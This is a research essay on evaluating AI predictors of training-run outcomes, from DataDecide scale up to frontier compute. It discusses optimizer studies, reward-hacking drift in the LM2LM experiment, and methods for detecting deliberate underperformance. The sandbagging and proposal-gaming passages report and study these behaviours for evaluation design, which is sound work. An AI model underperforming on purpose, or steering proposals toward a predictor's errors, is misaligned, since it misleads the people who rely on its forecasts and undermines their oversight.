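A system could beat every baseline on DataDecide and still give a frontier lab bad advice, because the lab's training runs are much larger. DataDecide's biggest models took about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP each. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, put most of the Claude models released in 2026 below 10²⁶ FLOP, many of them far below.

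| Training run | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of DataDecide's largest runs |
|---|---|---|
| DataDecide, 150 million parameters | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.02 |
| DataDecide, 1 billion parameters | 6 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| Largest Delphi model | 10²³ | 170 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 63,000 |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Under 10²⁶ | Under 170,000 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 830,000 |

Going from 150 million to 1 billion parameters multiplies compute by about 44. Three more increases of that size bring it to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a fourth exceeds the compute used for Grok 4. The gap in pretraining alone is smaller, because the Claude figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*. A reply there points out that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, the compute gap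 between a fixed suite and the frontier grows by a factor of 25 every two years.

### The case for transfer

A frontier developer doesn't have to extrapolate directly from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4 relied on models with at most a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of its compute, depending on the forecast, and a proxy with a thousandth of the compute of a 10²⁶ run still uses 10²³ FLOP. DataDecide covers similar ratios, since its 10-million-parameter runs use a ten-thousandth of the compute of its largest. An examiner can therefore set questions with the same ratio of target to proxy compute that a developer faces, but with far less compute in both runs.

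Much of the reasoning is also the same at every level, such as checking whether the small runs were well tuned and whether the gap between two configurations shrinks with size.

The examiner can check how stable a system's predictive skill is across scales by using larger proxy and target runs while keeping the ratio of their compute roughly fixed. With DataDecide, the examiner can ask for predictions at 60 million parameters from results at 10 million, at 530 million from 90 million, and at 1 billion from 150 million. In each case the target uses 35 to 44 times as much compute as the proxy, and the largest target uses about 280 times as much as the smallest. A second set of questions can keep the target fixed and vary the proxy.

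In both cases, the best quantity to plot is the system's lead over copying the small-scale order. Copying gets worse as the proxies shrink, so a system that falls from 84% to 75% while copying falls from 80% to 68% has become more useful. A constant lead would be evidence for transfer. But the plotted line would cover only a factor of 280, and extending it by another factor of 170,000 is a bolder extrapolation than any of the loss forecasts described earlier.

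### Advantages that grow or shrink with scale

The extrapolation fails if the right answers start to depend on things that small runs don't show. Optimizers are the best-studied case, and researchers disagree about them. In a 2025 comparison, Wen and colleagues found that Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew. Scaling laws they fitted to 16 runs of the two optimizers predicted that Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The ranking also depended on the amount of text, with Muon best at 20 to 80 tokens per parameter but behind two related optimizers, SOAP and Kron, at 160.

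In *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) suspect that poorly chosen hyperparameters explain why the advantage shrinks. They derived rules for adjusting the learning rate and the weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero) as a model grows. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer, Shampoo, stayed about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. When the hyperparameters were scaled incorrectly, the advantage quickly vanished. Small tuning errors matter this much because loss falls slowly with compute. If the exponent relating loss to compute is 0.05, a 2% difference in loss corresponds to a 40% difference in compute.

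A follow-up from the first group supports the idea that the fading is avoidable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) hold constant the overall size of each weight matrix and each update, a method they call Hyperball. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball was 20% to 30% faster than AdamW, compared with about 10% for ordinary Muon. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 159 billion tokens, and its loss ended 0.04 below AdamW's, but they picked the hyperparameters of both 8-billion-parameter runs by hand, so part of the difference could come from tuning.

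Longer training can also close an early gap between configurations. In *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026), the ADANA optimizer was behind Muon and SOAP in short runs but caught up with Muon in longer ones. Muon's advantage over AdamW stayed roughly constant, at 1.4 to 1.7 times for most training lengths.

Whether Muon still beats AdamW at 7 billion parameters depends on how the developer adjusts the weight decay. A system that has learned from the 2025 comparison that optimizer advantages shrink with scale would do well on questions from those runs and badly on questions from Qiu and colleagues' runs. A laboratory could not tell from either score how good the system's advice would be under the laboratory's own tuning rules.

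Other changes are scale-dependent, meaning that their benefit grows with training compute, and they may help little or even do harm in small runs (Davidson, 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). Researchers measure this benefit with the compute-equivalent gain, f(C). If the old method uses compute C, the new one reaches the same loss with C / f(C). In the made-up example, switching from configuration A to configuration B has a gain of 0.8 at C = 1, so B needs more compute than A, and a gain of 4.2 at C = 4,200.

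*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much compute algorithmic changes save in models with up to 29 million parameters. An LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach one loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Most other changes tested, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word positions, helped about equally at every scale. In the paper's extrapolation to 2023 levels of compute, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text made up 88% of the efficiency gains it could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale.

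That is a very long extrapolation from tiny models, so the exact share is doubtful. But if most of the progress at large scale does come from a few scale-dependent changes, a system's average score over hundreds of ordinary comparisons is a poor guide to whether it would recognize the next such change. DataDecide's 300 pairs may contain nothing comparable to the switch to transformers.

Gundlach and colleagues also found that combining improvements gave a smaller gain than their separate effects implied. Together, the changes they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, while the product of the separate gains was 21.7. A frontier configuration combines many changes, so even a system that judges each one correctly could badly overestimate their combined gain.

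### What the public record leaves out

By the time a laboratory chooses a configuration for a large run, it has usually eliminated the weak options, so the remaining choice is harder than a typical question from an open suite. Suppose results at small and large scale are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8. Copying the small-scale order then gets about 80% of all pairs right, as it does in DataDecide, but only about 65% of pairs within the top tenth at small scale. A system has more room to improve on the small-scale order among these top options, but its DataDecide score may come mostly from easier pairs. Reporting a separate score for pairs in which both options did well at small scale can partly correct for this.

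Published experiments also concentrate on dense models, in which every token passes through the whole network. Gundlach and colleagues couldn't test mixture-of-experts models cleanly in their setup, so they took their estimate of a twofold gain from other papers. *Hyperball May Not Be a Free Lunch* (2026), which critiques the Hyperball optimizer method, also deals mostly with dense pretraining. OLMoE and Marin's recent runs are useful exceptions, but they don't provide anything like DataDecide's full grid of options and sizes.

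Hardware can also determine which option wins. In a similar 2025 comparison, Semenov and colleagues found that the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars beat Muon. Wen and colleagues found the opposite and suspect that batch size, the amount of text processed per update, explains most of the disagreement. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, apparently on one to eight H100s. Wen and colleagues used 128 TPU chips, which stay fully busy only with batches of more than 400,000 tokens. Frontier clusters are far larger, so their developers face constraints that neither comparison covers.

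An advantage in tokens may also disappear when developers measure training time instead. Wen and colleagues report that Muon and similar optimizers add under 10% more computation per step with a good implementation. If the overhead were 10%, a 1.1-fold speedup in tokens would save no time.

The configuration with the lowest pretraining loss may not produce the best model after reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but notes that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A system could therefore forecast every pretraining loss correctly and still recommend the wrong model to build on. Testing for this requires records of several pretrained models that went through the same reinforcement learning, and open suites contain few such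 records.

### When proposals aim at the predictor

A benchmark has fixed questions, but a laboratory that trusted a predictor would use it on new proposals, and might train an agent to write proposals that the predictor rates highly. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (October 2026) tested what happens when an agent is trained this way.

Its method, LM2LM, uses reinforcement learning to train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, to propose changes to small language models. Running every proposal would take too much compute. If each took 45 GPU-hours, as one of the larger experiments did, 25,600 proposals would take more than a million GPU-hours. The reward is therefore the gain that GPT-6 Sol predicts for each proposal from 100 records of real experiments in its prompt, much as Claude Opus 5 did in Wang and colleagues' tests.

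When the records stayed fixed, training made the predictor much less accurate. It ranked 72% of pairs of new proposals correctly early on but only 37% by the end of training, which is worse than guessing. For example, it greatly overrated one change to NanoChat's optimizer. This led the agent to propose that change more often, from 30% of the training proposals for NanoChat to 79%, although the change made the model worse.

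The researchers largely fixed this by running new experiments. They paused training several times, ran the proposals the predictor then rated highest, and added the results to its records. Once the records included evidence that the NanoChat change was harmful, its share fell to 8%. The predictor's accuracy stayed above chance throughout and ended at 61%. On one set of late proposals, it was right 61% of the time with the updated records and 46% with the original ones.

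It also mattered which proposals the researchers ran. The agent's final proposals improved ordinary language models by an average of 0.017 bits per byte when the fresh runs covered the highest-rated proposals, and by 0.011 when they covered the same number chosen at random. Overestimates do the most damage among the highest-rated proposals, because training is about to reinforce them.

A score on a fixed benchmark probably overstates how well a predictor would do once a laboratory optimizes against that predictor. Even picking the top-rated proposal from a long list produces a milder version of this effect. If the errors in the predicted gains are independent of the true gains and have the same variance, on average half of the top proposal's predicted advantage is error.

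The repair is also much harder at frontier scale. The final tests used models with 115 to 486 million parameters, and the whole procedure needed only about 200 real runs. A laboratory can't refresh its records with 200 frontier runs, so it would have to use medium-sized ones. These would correct the predictor's mistakes about medium-sized models, but the agent could still come to favour changes that work at medium size and fail at full size.

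### What a low score can mean

A low score may mean that the system lacks the ability. Lyu and colleagues gave agents on MLS-Bench more search, more compute or more context, but none of these alone overcame the agents' weakness in planning experiments and validating methods. If several kinds of help leave a score unchanged, the system most likely lacks the ability.

But the examiner may also have failed to bring out an ability that the system has. GPT-5.6 Sol misjudged the effect of frozen embeddings when it forecast runs one at a time, yet it ordered every pair correctly when it compared them side by side. The kind of help also mattered in the LM2LM experiments. On ordinary language models, the untrained Qwen3.8-27B's proposals made results worse, with an average gain of −0.008 bits per byte. Putting 300 experimental records in the prompt raised the average to +0.004. Fine-tuning on the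 same records gave −0.012, while LM2LM's reinforcement learning gave +0.017. An examiner who had tried only fine-tuning would have concluded that training doesn't help. Reinforcement learning probably also taught the model something new, so the improvement doesn't measure how much the model could do before.

A system may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI measured this on safety research tasks in November 2026. Deliberately bad advice about a training run would be hard to tell from an honest mistake, because even good forecasters are often wrong. An examiner can check for it by presenting the same records with different stated purposes, such as planning for a more capable model and a forecasting exercise. Because the information is identical, a consistent difference in accuracy can't come from a lack of ability. It could still be a harmless effect of the wording, so the examiner should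 try several phrasings of each purpose.

A system can score well below chance without deliberately avoiding the right answers. The accuracy of LM2LM's fixed predictor fell to 37% because the proposals had drifted towards its errors.

### Testing on a laboratory's own decisions

A laboratory's archive of past decisions would provide stronger evidence. It presumably contains comparisons between runs of 10²² to 10²⁵ FLOP, including mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning, along with many options that the laboratory rejected late. An outside evaluator should choose the questions, because the laboratory could otherwise pick decisions that its system predicts well.

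The evaluator would list every decision from a fixed period that was followed by a larger run of at least one option, then draw a random sample. For each sampled decision, the evaluator would use dated logs and messages to reconstruct what the team knew that day. The system would get this reconstruction and give a probability for each option, or a forecast for the chosen one. The evaluator would then compare the system's answers with the later results and with what the team had expected.

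Outside evaluators may soon have this kind of access. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access to internal systems and data comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

Secrecy is still a serious obstacle. When OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models in November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the need for shared safety measures outweighed the concern (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan responded with Anthropic's own loss curve. These curves show how quickly each company's models improved, but an archive of decisions would also show which choices produced the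 improvement.

Secrecy also limits which systems the evaluator can test. A laboratory is unlikely to send its archive to a competitor's servers. The laboratory can test its own model, but that model may have learned the outcomes from internal code and documents. Running an open-weight model on the laboratory's own machines avoids both problems, though this doesn't test the systems the laboratory relies on.

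Hindsight can enter the records when a team rewrites its summary of an experiment after the large run, deletes the logs of a failed option, or renames the winner "baseline". The evaluator should therefore work from original logs and check when people last edited each document. Some decisions will also look clearer in the archive than they were, because people write more about the considerations that turned out to matter.

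The archive will seldom include a rejected option at full size, so the evaluator can ask about the largest scale at which the laboratory trained both options, for example by showing runs at 10²² FLOP and hiding those at 10²⁴. Routine internal measurements might supply more such pairs. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure algorithmic progress every few months and urges them to publish the data. If those measurements involve retraining an old method at a new scale, they provide the large-scale comparison that is usually missing.

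Even a good archive may yield few questions. A score of 70% on 30 independent decisions has a 95% interval of about 54% to 86%, and decisions about the same model are not independent. A laboratory could build a cleaner set by having both the system and the team record a probability before each decision to scale up. For some close decisions, it could also train the rejected option one step further, so that the evaluator has a result to compare.
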